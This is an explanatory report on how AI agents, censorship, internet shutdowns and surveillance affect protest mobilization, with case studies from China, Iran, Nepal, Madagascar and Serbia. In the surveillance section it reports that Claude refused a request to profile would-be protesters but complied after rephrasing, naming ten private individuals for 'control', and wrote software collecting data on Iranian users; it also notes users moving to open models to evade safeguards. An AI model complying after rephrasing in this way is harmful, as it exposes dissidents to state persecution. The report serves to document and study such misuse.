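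It may be easier to dismiss a genuine video as fake now than when Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments in 2021 and 2022, before convincing AI video became widely available. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found in a newer experiment that discrediting genuine recordings as fake may succeed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to Ardol, a Sudanese public figure who said that opponents had used AI to make a damaging recording. Most commenters rejected this because they thought AI couldn't produce the insider jokes and local slang, a reason that gets weaker as models improve. Many also cited his reputation. Commenters aren't a representative sample of the public, so their replies don't show how many silent readers believed him.

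These studies all concern a person denying evidence about himself. Applying them to an official who calls somebody else's protest fake is an inference. If it holds, the liar's dividend should be larger against letters and online comments, which exist only as text, than against a crowd that hundreds of people have filmed. Opponents can still admit that a filmed crowd exists but claim that somebody paid for it.

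### Accusations that somebody checked

Opponents of the Utah data center faced both kinds of accusation. Kevin O'Leary, the television investor behind the project, said after the May meeting that more than 90 percent of the protesters had been paid and bussed in. He offered no evidence, and reporting by The Salt Lake Tribune contradicted him, according to an earlier article by Quiroz-Gutierrez. He also said that hostile comments on his social media accounts came from bots, and blamed China.

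On Fox News he said that his staff had studied internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah". He meant Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates. Both had criticized the project online, but neither was leading the opposition. According to the Alliance, he claimed that the Chinese Communist Party had sent it millions of dollars. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), a report by NPR, found that the Alliance's tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade.

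On June 25 O'Leary wrote that he had "no evidence" that China funded either organization or the three people he had named. He later confirmed to FOX 13 News that he had received a legal demand letter before posting the correction. Fox News apologized the next day. KSL NewsRadio reported that Todd Weiler, a state senator who had repeated the claim, wrote "I was duped".

The two organizations and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation in July. The defendants have asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that their statements were protected speech (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims as fact*). Another Utah resident has since filed a similar suit, according to KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims*.

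The accusation does not seem to have helped the project much. By July, O'Leary had cut the project to 20,000 acres, with only half of that open to development.

President Donald Trump made a similar accusation at Davos on January 21, 2026, when he dismissed demonstrations in Minnesota against his immigration crackdown as "fake protests done by agitators and professional insurrectionists". The fact-checkers Briceño and Sherman (2026) rated this false in *Critics of Minnesota anti-ICE protests falsely call protesters paid*. The accusation can sound somewhat plausible because professional organizers commonly take part in protests, but news reports, people on the ground and outside experts all described thousands of Minnesotans protesting voluntarily.

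### Accusations that remain open

Other accusers name nobody, which makes their claims much harder to disprove. In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said of local opposition to data centers that "some of this is foreign-sourced dark money". Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that pro-AI groups asked Congress to investigate, and that a House committee chairman accused American nonprofits of taking Chinese money and stirring up opposition. Another chairman asked the FBI and two of the president's technology advisers what evidence the government had.

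The charge combines several claims that need separate answers. OpenAI found foreign accounts posting against American data centers. Alethea, a company that tracks influence campaigns, found more such posts, including some from pro-Kremlin accounts and Chinese and Iranian state media. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, an opinion article by Richards (2026), objects that nearly all of Alethea's examples repost or translate genuine American journalism, such as thermal images that PBS had broadcast. Alethea does not dispute this.

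Alethea warned of "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition" if the activity continued, but told Richards that its analysis did not try to measure the posts' impact. A large foreign effect on public opinion is unlikely because domestic opposition is so widespread. In a Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities. A poll is much harder to flood than an inbox because the pollster chooses whom to ask.

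Nobody has produced good evidence that China pays data center protesters. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that his team hadn't found much sign of a coordinated Chinese effort. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but saw no need for them when real people already held these views. Experts interviewed for WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* were also skeptical. Ryan Fedasiuk of the conservative American Enterprise Institute considers Chinese propaganda against data centers a real problem. But in a post quoted in Reader Supported News' *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration See a Foreign Plot*, he warned that telling Americans China had paid for their opinions would not win them over.

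Accusing a movement of being fake takes little effort, so the reasoning about letters applies to accusations too. An accusation helps an official only if accusers make it more often against fake movements than against real ones. Investors who blame China whenever residents object would do so whether the movement was real or fake. O'Leary's claims put him at legal risk once he named people who could sue, while a remark about unnamed donors carries no such risk.

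Partial truths can make an accusation look better supported than it is. 404 Media examined the claim that opposition to Flock, a company that makes license-plate cameras, is Chinese propaganda. The evidence for the claim included an article about Flock from a news outlet that had received money from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in China. The funding was real, but the article was one of thousands about the company, and few people seem to have shared it.

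Accusations of fake support can also do harm without convincing any official, because potential protesters hear them too. In the threshold model, when people discounted the turnout they saw by just 10 percent, the protest never grew beyond one person.

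## How governments respond: censorship, shutdowns and surveillance

Officials who cannot convince the public that a protest is fake can still make it harder to join by deleting the posts that announce it, cutting the network that carries them, or identifying the people who turn up. Deletions and shutdowns make protests harder to coordinate, a difficulty that AI agents reduce. Surveillance makes taking part more dangerous, and agents do little to reduce that danger.

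### Deleting the posts that bring people together

Most of what researchers know about large-scale censorship comes from China. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services soon after they appeared, then checked which had been deleted. Censors had removed about 13 percent. Harsh criticism of officials and policies mostly stayed up, but posts about events that had drawn crowds, or might, tended to be deleted within a day, whichever side the writer took. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, a rumor that iodized salt protected against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. Censors deleted a large share of the posts about the salt rush, although it had nothing to do with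 the government.

That method misses posts that a site holds back before anyone sees them, so for *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014) the same researchers opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own. They also set up a social media site inside China and asked the software supplier's support staff how to censor it. The Chinese sites again censored posts about protests and other gatherings far more often than posts about other events, even when they praised the government.

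If people join a protest only once enough others have, it makes sense for Beijing to allow complaints about a corrupt mayor, which help it monitor him, but censor photographs of crowds outside his office. A photograph of 2,000 protesters could bring out everyone who was waiting for a crowd of that size or smaller.

Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019) that much of the criticism censors left online concerned policies on which the government had invited comment, so censors may tolerate less than the finding suggests. The data behind the finding are also from 2011 to 2014, and China's controls have tightened since.

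Censorship on this scale used to take a lot of labor. King and his colleagues reported that a single site might employ up to 1,000 censors, because keyword filters worked badly and users invented puns to get around them. Language models handle puns much better. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 example posts for training a model to flag sensitive content, including complaints about rural poverty and police extortion. It is unclear whether anyone had used the model.

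*Puppets or partners?* suggests that dissidents could use AI to reword their posts to evade censorship, but censors have an advantage against calls to gather. Thousands of strangers have to understand such a post, so a model that interprets text as well as they do will usually detect it.

Censorship fails most clearly when it is sudden and affects people who had no interest in politics. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the mass protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), found that many Instagram users in mainland China responded by installing software to get around the block. The software also let them reach Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and many opened accounts there.

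### Changing the subject

China's government also writes many social media posts itself. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analyzed leaked emails from the propaganda office of one district in Jiangxi province, including more than 43,000 posts that writers had reported to their superiors. Nearly all the writers were government employees, and they hardly ever argued with critics, contrary to the popular belief that the state paid them 50 cents a post to do so. They praised China, its revolutionary martyrs and its holidays, often in bursts when unrest had happened or seemed likely. Extrapolating from this district, the researchers estimated about 448 million such posts a year nationwide, a figure that depends on how typical the district was.

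Cheerful posts make news of a protest harder to find for people who haven't heard about it, and they let the government avoid an argument that would draw attention to the grievance. They don't make it harder to coordinate for anyone who already knows the time and place.

A more targeted version came to light in August 2025, when The New York Times reported on 399 pages of GoLaxy documents obtained by researchers at Vanderbilt University. GoLaxy is a Beijing company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the documents, it built a system that gathers social media data, profiles individual users and writes messages tailored to each, partly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2020, as Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, GoLaxy searched some 180,000 Twitter accounts for participants in the debate and for opinion leaders. Before Taiwan's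 January 2024 election, it collected material on politicians and proposed ways to weaken the governing party.

GoLaxy denied that it had built a bot network or a psychological profiling tool. Its documents are partly sales material, so they are better evidence of what Chinese agencies might buy than of what the system achieved. The Hong Kong work predates DeepSeek's models by several years, and arrests under the new law are enough to explain why protest stopped there. Taiwan's voters elected the candidate Beijing opposed.

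### Cutting the connection

Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most in any year since the digital rights group Access Now and its partners began keeping records in 2016. Their count includes blocks on particular platforms as well as full blackouts. Of these shutdowns, 125 happened during armed conflict and 64 during protests or political instability. In Togo, where protests broke out in June, the authorities made the internet too slow to use from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months.

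An internet shutdown makes nearly every part of organizing harder at once. It also cuts off access to most AI agents, which run on remote servers. A model running on a laptop could still draft a leaflet but could not send it to anyone.

Iran has repeatedly used internet shutdowns against protests. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), from IODA, a project that measures internet outages worldwide, traces how the government's methods changed. In November 2019 the government mostly withdrew the routing announcements that other networks use to reach Iranian ones, and the country was almost entirely offline for about five days. During the 2022 protests it cut only mobile connections, and only at night, for roughly 100 hours in all, so businesses with fixed lines could keep working.

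Iran's blackout of January 2026 was much harsher. It began at 8 p.m. on January 8, during protests over the cost of living, and lasted nearly 20 days. It was apparently so rushed that it also took down the country's domestic network and the SIM cards that exempt officials from such cuts. Security forces killed thousands of people. Rosson and Anthonio report that by February 12 the US-based rights group HRANA had confirmed 7,002 deaths and was still investigating more than 11,000 other cases.

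A second blackout followed the American and Israeli attacks of February 28 and lasted 88 days, until access was partially restored on May 26. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) calls it the longest nationwide shutdown its annual survey has recorded. Although the war prompted this blackout, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) notes that the restrictions had begun months earlier in response to protest, and that many remained in June.

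Shutdowns are expensive for the governments that order them. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct loss at $30 million to $40 million a day, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Over 88 days, that comes to $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion. These losses give officials a reason to reconnect, but Iran has been looking for ways to reduce them. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) describes "Internet Pro", which the government introduced in April to give officials and approved businesses access to the global internet while everyone else stayed on the domestic network. If the system works, the next blackout will cost the state less, and its staff will keep their AI tools. It had not solved the problem by late April, when online retail had collapsed and some 10 million people who depend on the digital economy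 were still cut off.

### Whether shutdowns stop protests

Egypt's government cut off internet and mobile phone service on January 28, 2011, during the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak. Navid Hassanpour's *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) found that protest in Cairo then spread from Tahrir Square to many more parts of the city. He argued that people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves, and organized with whoever was nearby. But activists had already planned large marches from mosques all over Cairo for that day, a Friday, so the protests would probably have spread to some extent anyway.

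Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) draws on many cases, because Indian authorities order shutdowns so often. He found that violent protest tended to increase under a shutdown while peaceful protest did not. A riot needs much less communication than a peaceful march, whose organizers have to set a route and time and keep participants disciplined. But officials impose shutdowns where they expect trouble, so it is difficult to separate the effect of a shutdown from the reason for it.

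Neither study supports the claim that shutdowns reliably prevent protest, and neither shows that they always spread it. Iran's government suppressed the movement in January 2026, but it was shooting protesters at the same time, and nobody can tell how much the blackout contributed beyond hiding the killing.

Shutdowns also deprive the state of information. In *Repression Technology* (2020), the political scientist Anita Gohdes compared parts of Syria with more and less internet access during the civil war. Government forces more often killed specific individuals where people were online, and killed more indiscriminately where they were not. A government that wants to identify organizers therefore has a reason to leave the network on.

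### Watching the participants

Surveillance deters people who rely on large crowds for safety. Suppose police can identify 100 people after any march. Each marcher's risk of being identified is 50 percent in a crowd of 200 and 1 percent in a crowd of 10,000. A woman who will accept a 5 percent risk joins once about 2,000 others are there. If software lets police identify half of any crowd, her risk is 50 percent at every size, and she will not join however large the crowd is. Police would still need officers, courts and cells to punish everyone they identified, but some penalties, such as an automatic fine or a call to an employer, take few staff.

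Some evidence suggests that facial recognition surveillance reduces protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues matched Chinese local governments' purchases of the technology with records of unrest. Governments bought more of it after unrest. Good weather usually brings out more protesters, but this effect was smaller in places that had bought more of the technology.

AI surveillance does not always prevent an uprising, as Iran shows. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), by the security company Recorded Future, cites leaked records indicating that Iran's security apparatus has had the Russian facial recognition system FindFace since August 2019. Nationwide protests still broke out that November, in 2022 and from December 2025. The company found no new kind of AI surveillance in the January 2026 crackdown, though it thinks police very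 likely used FindFace to track people down.

The most detailed recent cases come from AI companies that found their own models being used for surveillance. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on operations it had cut off between January and July. Some of the systems were already running, while others had not moved beyond testing.

| System | What it does | Stage it had reached |
|---|---|---|
| Mali, "Lakana 360" | Monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and writes a dossier on any phone number | In use; runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban did not stop it |
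| Iran, Firefox extension disguised as a prayer-times tool | Collects the identities of social media users in bulk | In use |
| Iran, analysis of 155,216 tweets | Picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts | Carried out |
| China, municipal cyber police | Queries a government surveillance database and writes daily reports on sensitive incidents | In use |
| China, local state security bureau | Writes daily briefings on overseas activists and civil society groups | In use, with a staff manual |
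| China, dashboard for monitoring people at home | Tracks politically sensitive posts | Under test |
| S2T, a commercial vendor | Sorts social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and political leaning | Pilot; no evidence of use against real targets |

Mali's platform is the most relevant to organizing because it can recognize a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer from phone data that people are meeting in secret. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the builder had the check for one removed from the part of the platform that writes dossiers. The state security bureau in China asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. If an agent helps organizers publish a march's route, the police can see it too.

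Claude refused some of these requests and carried out others. It refused to write one report on Chinese citizens whom officials wanted to keep from protesting, but complied when the user rephrased the request, producing guidance that named 10 private individuals for "control". In Iran it refused explicit requests for profiles but wrote much of the software that collected the data for them. Refusals also do little to stop users who can switch to other models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some users move to open models once the company's safeguards get in their way.

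OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents at home and abroad. The reports listed more than 100 tactics. Officers filed thousands of false complaints to get accounts suspended, and opened Bluesky accounts in the names of well-known dissidents before the dissidents could. They spread a fake obituary of one activist, with photographs of a gravestone. According to the user, operators once posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident living in America.

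Governments use these tactics against the few accounts that many others follow. One target was Li Ying, who posts as "Teacher Li" and shared footage of China's 2022 protests that domestic platforms had deleted. If an account like his disappears, thousands of people lose a way to see how many others are protesting.

One official wrote the reports for superiors, who presumably wanted to read about success. OpenAI matched some of the claims to material online, such as the fake obituary. Most of the posts reached few people. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got over 300 shares or comments. According to the user, some dissidents posted less or gave up. Li's account was still active at the end of November 2025.

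### How many people repression takes

East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff in 1989, plus well over 150,000 informants, to watch 16 million people. A state that needs so many helpers has to keep them loyal, and some leak, look away or refuse. In Leipzig on October 9, 1989, the forces assembled against some 70,000 marchers did not fire. Lazar and Cuéllar worry that AI agents would remove this check. If software can read the messages, choose the suspects and write the files, a ruler needs the cooperation of far fewer people.

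Some of Anthropic's cases suggest that AI can reduce the number of people needed for surveillance. One consultant in Mali used Claude in place of an engineering team. According to Anthropic's summary, a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month.

Klein himself is more cautious, telling Axios that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. Nearly all the targets in the report belong to groups these states have pursued for decades, such as Tibetans, Uyghurs and Iranian exiles. The Chinese user in OpenAI's case also described a large staff working with AI, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others, all with access to AI models.

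Cheaper surveillance can still reach more people within the same groups. Anthropic found files on cardinals and exiled leaders, but also on an instructor at a college connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. A bureau with few analysts might have skipped her. Neither company can see how many people these offices watched before they had AI, so the size of the change is unknown.

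So far, governments have saved on desk work. Iran's crackdown in January still took armed men who were willing to shoot, and a ruler without them could have identified people but had nobody to send after them. The check that Lazar and Cuéllar describe has weakened for work such as reading and sorting, but it survives where officials have to use force.

### Democracies

Some democracies use the same measures, but their courts can strike them down. India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, second only to Myanmar's 95. Almost all of India's shutdowns are regional (Internet Society, 2026). France blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during riots in May 2024, and its highest administrative court ruled the block unlawful in April 2025. The court accepted that a government may suspend a platform in exceptional circumstances, but only for a limited time while it looks for milder measures. The court of the West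 African bloc ECOWAS also ruled a shutdown in Senegal unlawful in 2025. In Kenya, bloggers and civil society groups are challenging four shutdowns in the High Court.

These rulings came long after the unrest ended, too late to help the people who were cut off, but they may discourage future shutdowns.

Protests without leaders are a particular problem for police in democracies, who are used to agreeing on the route and the stewards with an organizer beforehand. When nobody registers a march, as happened with many of the German marches of October 31, 2026, police have to get this information from public posts. During the protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, the American company Dataminr passed posts about planned demonstrations to police departments, The Intercept reported. In June 2025, US border authorities flew Predator drones over protests in Los Angeles. Monitoring posts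 may be reasonable when the purpose is to close a road in time, but the posts also identify the people who wrote them. Monitoring can also mislead police, who have to staff a march even if the fifty accounts announcing it are invented.

Governments have also tried to widen their powers over assembly. In 2023 Britain's government redefined "serious" disruption so that police could restrict any protest that caused "more than minor" disruption. The Court of Appeal confirmed in May 2025 that the change was unlawful. That October the government announced plans to let police consider the cumulative disruption from repeated protests. This power would matter more if AI agents make it easy to call a march every week.

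In the United States, the main dispute has been over the use of soldiers. President Trump sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles in June 2025 over the objections of California's governor, and tried to send them to Chicago that autumn. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let the Chicago deployment go ahead while the case continued.

### When a crackdown brings out more people

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. By most estimates, Budapest's march that June drew 100,000 to 200,000 people, far more than any before it. The fine was at most about €500, and the ban had turned a yearly parade into a protest against the government, which gave people who had never attended a reason to come. The police later said they would not pursue the participants.

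In July 2025 the British government outlawed the group Palestine Action under terrorism law, which made it a crime to show support for it. Campaigners responded with a conditional pledge. They asked people to sit in Parliament Square with placards supporting the group, and said they would go ahead only if 500 signed up. On August 9 police arrested more than 500 people. The organizers raised the condition to 1,000, and on September 6 police arrested nearly 900. Acting in large numbers also gave the signers some protection, because the courts would struggle with so many cases. In February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban unlawful, though it stayed in force while the government appealed.

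Anger seems to be a large part of the reaction. S. Erdem Aytaç, Luis Schiumerini and Susan Stokes ran experiments in Turkey after the 2013 Gezi Park protests, which had grown when police attacked a small camp. In *Why Do People Join Backlash Protests?* (2018), they found that people's emotional response to the violence explained their willingness to join better than anything they learned from it about the government or the odds of success. People can only respond this way if they find out about the violence. Tanzania's government cut the internet for five days during the October 2025 election violence, and the footage mostly came out afterwards, too late to bring anyone onto the streets that week.

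Measures that hit people who had no part in the protest are the most likely to backfire. Blocking a platform affects everyone who used it to talk to relatives or sell goods, whereas a facial recognition match affects one marcher. Nepal's platform ban in September 2025 backfired in this way. Mild punishments that many people can share also tend to fail. Killing on the scale of Iran's in January 2026 can suppress a movement, as force did in East Germany in 1953. A government that wants to avoid both backlash and mass killing may do better to leave small causes alone, since people in the simulation spread out among many groups when joining was easy.

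## What mobilization leads to, and the risks to democratic stability

A crowd that gets past the censors and the police may still not achieve its aims. On February 15, 2003, millions of people in hundreds of cities marched against an invasion of Iraq, and about a month later the United States and Britain invaded. AI agents make crowds easier to gather, so the agents' effect on politics depends on what crowds achieve and on whether a crowd that forms in days achieves less than one that took months.

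### Why a large crowd need not win

Chenoweth (2025) argues in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* that mass movements win largely by getting some of a ruler's soldiers, police, civil servants, business allies or state media to stop cooperating. In Serbia in 2000, police pretended not to hear an order to fire on people protesting against Slobodan Milošević's attempt to steal an election. Activists listening on stolen walkie-talkies realized they had won. A large and varied crowd makes such a refusal more likely, but a government whose helpers stay loyal can wait for the crowd to go home. A general strike is harder to wait out because it stops the economy.

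The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that officials used to have more reason to fear a big march. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months finding buses, food and a sound system, and settling quarrels among civil rights groups, unions and churches. This dull work taught them to trust one another and make decisions together, and anyone who saw the crowd could infer that they could also run a boycott or turn out voters.

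A movement that fills a square within days through social media may be unable to respond when the government offers a concession or simply waits, because nobody yet has the authority to negotiate or call for a different tactic. People keep repeating whatever worked first, which Tufekci calls a tactical freeze. In Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013, the protesters had no agreed representatives, so the government picked some of the people it would talk to. Police cleared the park a few days later.

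The usual argument for leaderless movements is that police cannot stop them by arresting leaders. When Madagascar's authorities tried this in September 2025, arresting two of the three city councillors who had called the first march, the arrests only raised tension, according to Ikala Paingotra's *Un an de Refondation* (2026). Hong Kong's leaderless movement of 2019 lasted for months and helped pro-democracy parties win that November's local elections, but it did not survive the national security law and the mass arrests that followed. A loose structure can help a movement survive arrests while doing little to help it decide what to do after a victory.

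AI agents could help here or make things worse. Chenoweth thinks activists could spend more time on strategy if they had to produce less content. If Tufekci is right, however, doing the chores of organizing also teaches activists to work through disagreements. A tenants' association whose agent books the hall, drafts the demands and schedules the speakers may face the landlord before its members have ever had to settle an argument among themselves. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

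### How often mass campaigns succeed

The best-known figures come from *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020), which covers 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a country's leadership or win independence for a territory. Of these, 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods such as marches, strikes and boycotts. A campaign counts as a success if it brought down the government or won independence within a year of its peak. The first three rows of the table cover the 565 campaigns that had ended.

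| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Armed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |
| Success since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded most often in the 1990s, when 65 percent achieved their goals. The success rate has since roughly halved, even though people launched more campaigns in the 2010s than in any earlier decade, 96 compared with 60 in the 2000s.

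In 2020, Chenoweth attributed the falling success rate of nonviolent campaigns mostly to changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign drew 2.7 percent of the population at its peak in the 1990s and only 1.3 percent after 2010. Movements relied too much on demonstrations, which are easy to call online, and neglected strikes. More than half had a violent fringe, up from about a third, which gave governments an excuse for repression. Chenoweth was less convinced that the regimes facing protest were unusually strong, because many look stable until just before they fall. Chenoweth also thought the United States' retreat from promoting democracy explained little, because foreign governments had rarely decided the outcome.

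By 2025 Chenoweth was stressing that governments have learned from one another how to defeat protest, which the earlier article had treated as only a possibility. They pay off insiders, split the security forces so that one unit's defection does not spread, and train police to see protesters as tools of foreign enemies. In Myanmar, the military cut off access to Facebook to stop people from organizing, restored it when there was news of an atrocity that would frighten them, and then cut it again.

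Two facts favor this second explanation, or at least suggest that digital organizing isn't the only cause. Armed rebellions, which don't depend on social media, have also become less successful. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, date the start of the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success to 2001, before Facebook or Twitter existed. Social media may have deepened a decline that had other causes.

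Easier organizing can also lower the success rate without weakening any movement. Suppose that 30 of the 60 campaigns in the first decade succeeded. In the second, easier organizing leads people to launch 36 more that would not have started before, and 3 of those succeed. The success rate drops from 50 percent to 34 percent, although three more campaigns have won. The numbers of successes are invented, but Chenoweth's figures and the drop in average size are compatible with this account. If agents let even weaker movements reach the streets, the rate could fall further even if strong movements succeed as often as before.

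The definition of success matters too. A movement counts as successful if the government fell, whoever took over, but not if it won an election two years after its largest march. Chenoweth's own Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost about 90 percent of the time since 2010, a much bleaker figure. The two figures probably count different movements, so they don't establish a trend.

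### Nepal

In the summer of 2025, young Nepalis shared videos that contrasted the luxuries of politicians' children with ordinary life. The most notorious picture showed a Christmas tree made of designer boxes, in a country where a quarter of the people are poor. On September 4 the government of K.P. Sharma Oli blocked 26 social media apps whose owners had not registered under new rules. It argued that people with fake accounts were spreading hatred and false news. Activists had already called a protest against corruption for September 8, and the ban gave many more people a reason to go.

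The organizers had expected fewer than a thousand people. About 30,000 came, according to *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election* (Gyawali, 2026), an account by a Nepali student. Some stormed the parliament building, police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. The government withdrew the ban, but footage of the shooting had already spread widely. On September 9, larger and angrier crowds burned parliament and the main government complex, and Oli resigned. The army imposed a curfew. *Gen-Z revolution changes Nepal's politics, but economy struggles to keep pace* (IANS, 2026) puts the deaths over the two days at 77.

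The protesters now had nobody to speak for them. Many had been discussing slogans and meeting places on the chat platform Discord, using a server that belonged to Hami Nepal, a volunteer group that began with relief work after the 2015 earthquake. Now people on the server argued about who should run the country, and some asked, "Does anyone understand how the constitution works in this kind of situation?" Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice, won half of the votes in a poll on the server. According to Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord*, military leaders and the president accepted the result as a legitimate way out of the crisis. Karki became interim prime minister on September 12.

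The poll was very weak as an election. Only 7,586 of the server's 154,300 members voted, and Karki won with about 3,800 votes in a country of some 30 million people. Members could also join from anywhere in the world. One observer told BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, that Hami Nepal had used the server to "legitimise their choice". In *The Birth of Modern Democracy at a Constitutional Cost*, Gupta questions the appointment on constitutional grounds, since a prime minister would normally come from parliament. The poll worked better as a way to coordinate. The president and the army needed a name that angry young people would accept, and the server's members chose one in three days.

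There is evidence that people used AI during Nepal's September uprising, but none that AI agents organized it. According to Dudraj (2026), in *NHRC finds organised misuse of technology during September protests*, Nepal's National Human Rights Commission found that AI-generated pictures and videos of parliament and other state buildings on fire had circulated before the protest. The commission concluded that one group had been planning a peaceful march while another prepared destruction online. The pictures are weak evidence of a plan, because people also make such images to vent anger. There is stronger evidence in two examples that did not need AI. A TikTok account told people to bring petrol bombs, and a fake police page on Facebook claimed that officers could not use force against students in school uniform and urged students to wear it.

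Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, estimated that 34 percent of the profiles it analyzed on X during the protests were fake. Onlinekhabar reported this as a third of the online discussion in *AI and fake accounts drove one third of online buzz*, but Cyabra found that the fake profiles produced only 11.5 percent of the engagement. On average, a fake profile therefore produced about a quarter as much engagement as a real one. The study also provides little information about TikTok, Instagram and Discord, where much of the movement was active.

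Nepal voted on March 5, 2026. More than 800,000 people had newly registered, over two-thirds of them from Generation Z, according to Chatham House's *Nepal’s general election will test the political power of Gen Z* (2026). The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won close to two-thirds of the seats. Its candidate for prime minister, the rapper and former Kathmandu mayor Balendra Shah, beat Oli in Oli's constituency by almost 50,000 votes.

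The new government has disappointed some of the people who brought it to power. Injured protesters and bereaved families complain that it has not delivered the medical care and jobs it promised them, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal's politics* (2026). Shah's cabinet had Oli arrested at once, and the Supreme Court ordered his release a few days later. *Nepal's Gen-Z Protest and Violence* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the human rights commission recommended investigating 17 of the ruling party's members of parliament over the violence of September 9. The commission also blamed the army for failing to protect state buildings. Nepal still changed its government through a competitive election within six months, which few uprisings achieve.

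### Madagascar and Serbia

Young people in Madagascar, inspired partly by Nepal, began protesting on September 25, 2025 against water and power cuts. The gendarmes' brutality stalled the movement for more than two weeks. On October 11 Colonel Michael Randrianirina, who led the army unit CAPSAT, told the security forces to stop attacking protesters, and his soldiers came out to protect them. President Andry Rajoelina fled the next day. Four officers then took power, and the constitutional court approved.

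This campaign succeeded by Chenoweth's definition, but a year later the activists' basic demands remain unmet, according to allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (2026), and the presidential election is not due until late 2027. In *Un an après le coup d'État militaire*, a commentary for Amnesty International, wa Nciko accuses Randrianirina of using the law against critics and seeking powers to monitor them online. allAfrica's *Madagascar Marks Uprising Anniversary as Russian Influence Grows* (2026) reports that Russian military trainers and donated weapons have arrived since the takeover. Some Malagasy writers suspect that troll farms secretly supported the youth movement, but they have not shown it.

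In both Nepal and Madagascar, the government fell when the armed forces stopped defending it, and what followed depended heavily on what the officers wanted. Nepal's generals accepted a civilian leader, while Madagascar's colonel took the presidency. The young protesters were not organized enough to decide who would govern, as Tufekci's argument would predict. Organizers who use AI agents to mobilize crowds faster would face the same situation sooner, and would probably be no better prepared for it.

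Serbia's students took much longer. Their protests began after a railway station canopy in Novi Sad collapsed in November 2024 and killed 16 people. They had no leaders either, but they voted on decisions in open assemblies at their faculties and walked from town to town to meet people who distrusted them. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, their activism helped unseat the country's longtime leader, Aleksandar Vučić, in an election in 2026. It is too early to tell how the new leadership will govern. Still, the Serbian case suggests that taking time to organize mattered more than having leaders, since a movement without leaders built much of the capacity that Tufekci thinks quick movements lack.

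### More frequent and more volatile unrest

AI agents could bring more protests and riots, with sizes and outcomes that are harder to predict. In Granovetter's model, more gatherings are enough to produce more large riots. Mass campaigns were already becoming more common before AI agents existed. The organizers in Nepal misjudged their turnout by a factor of about thirty.

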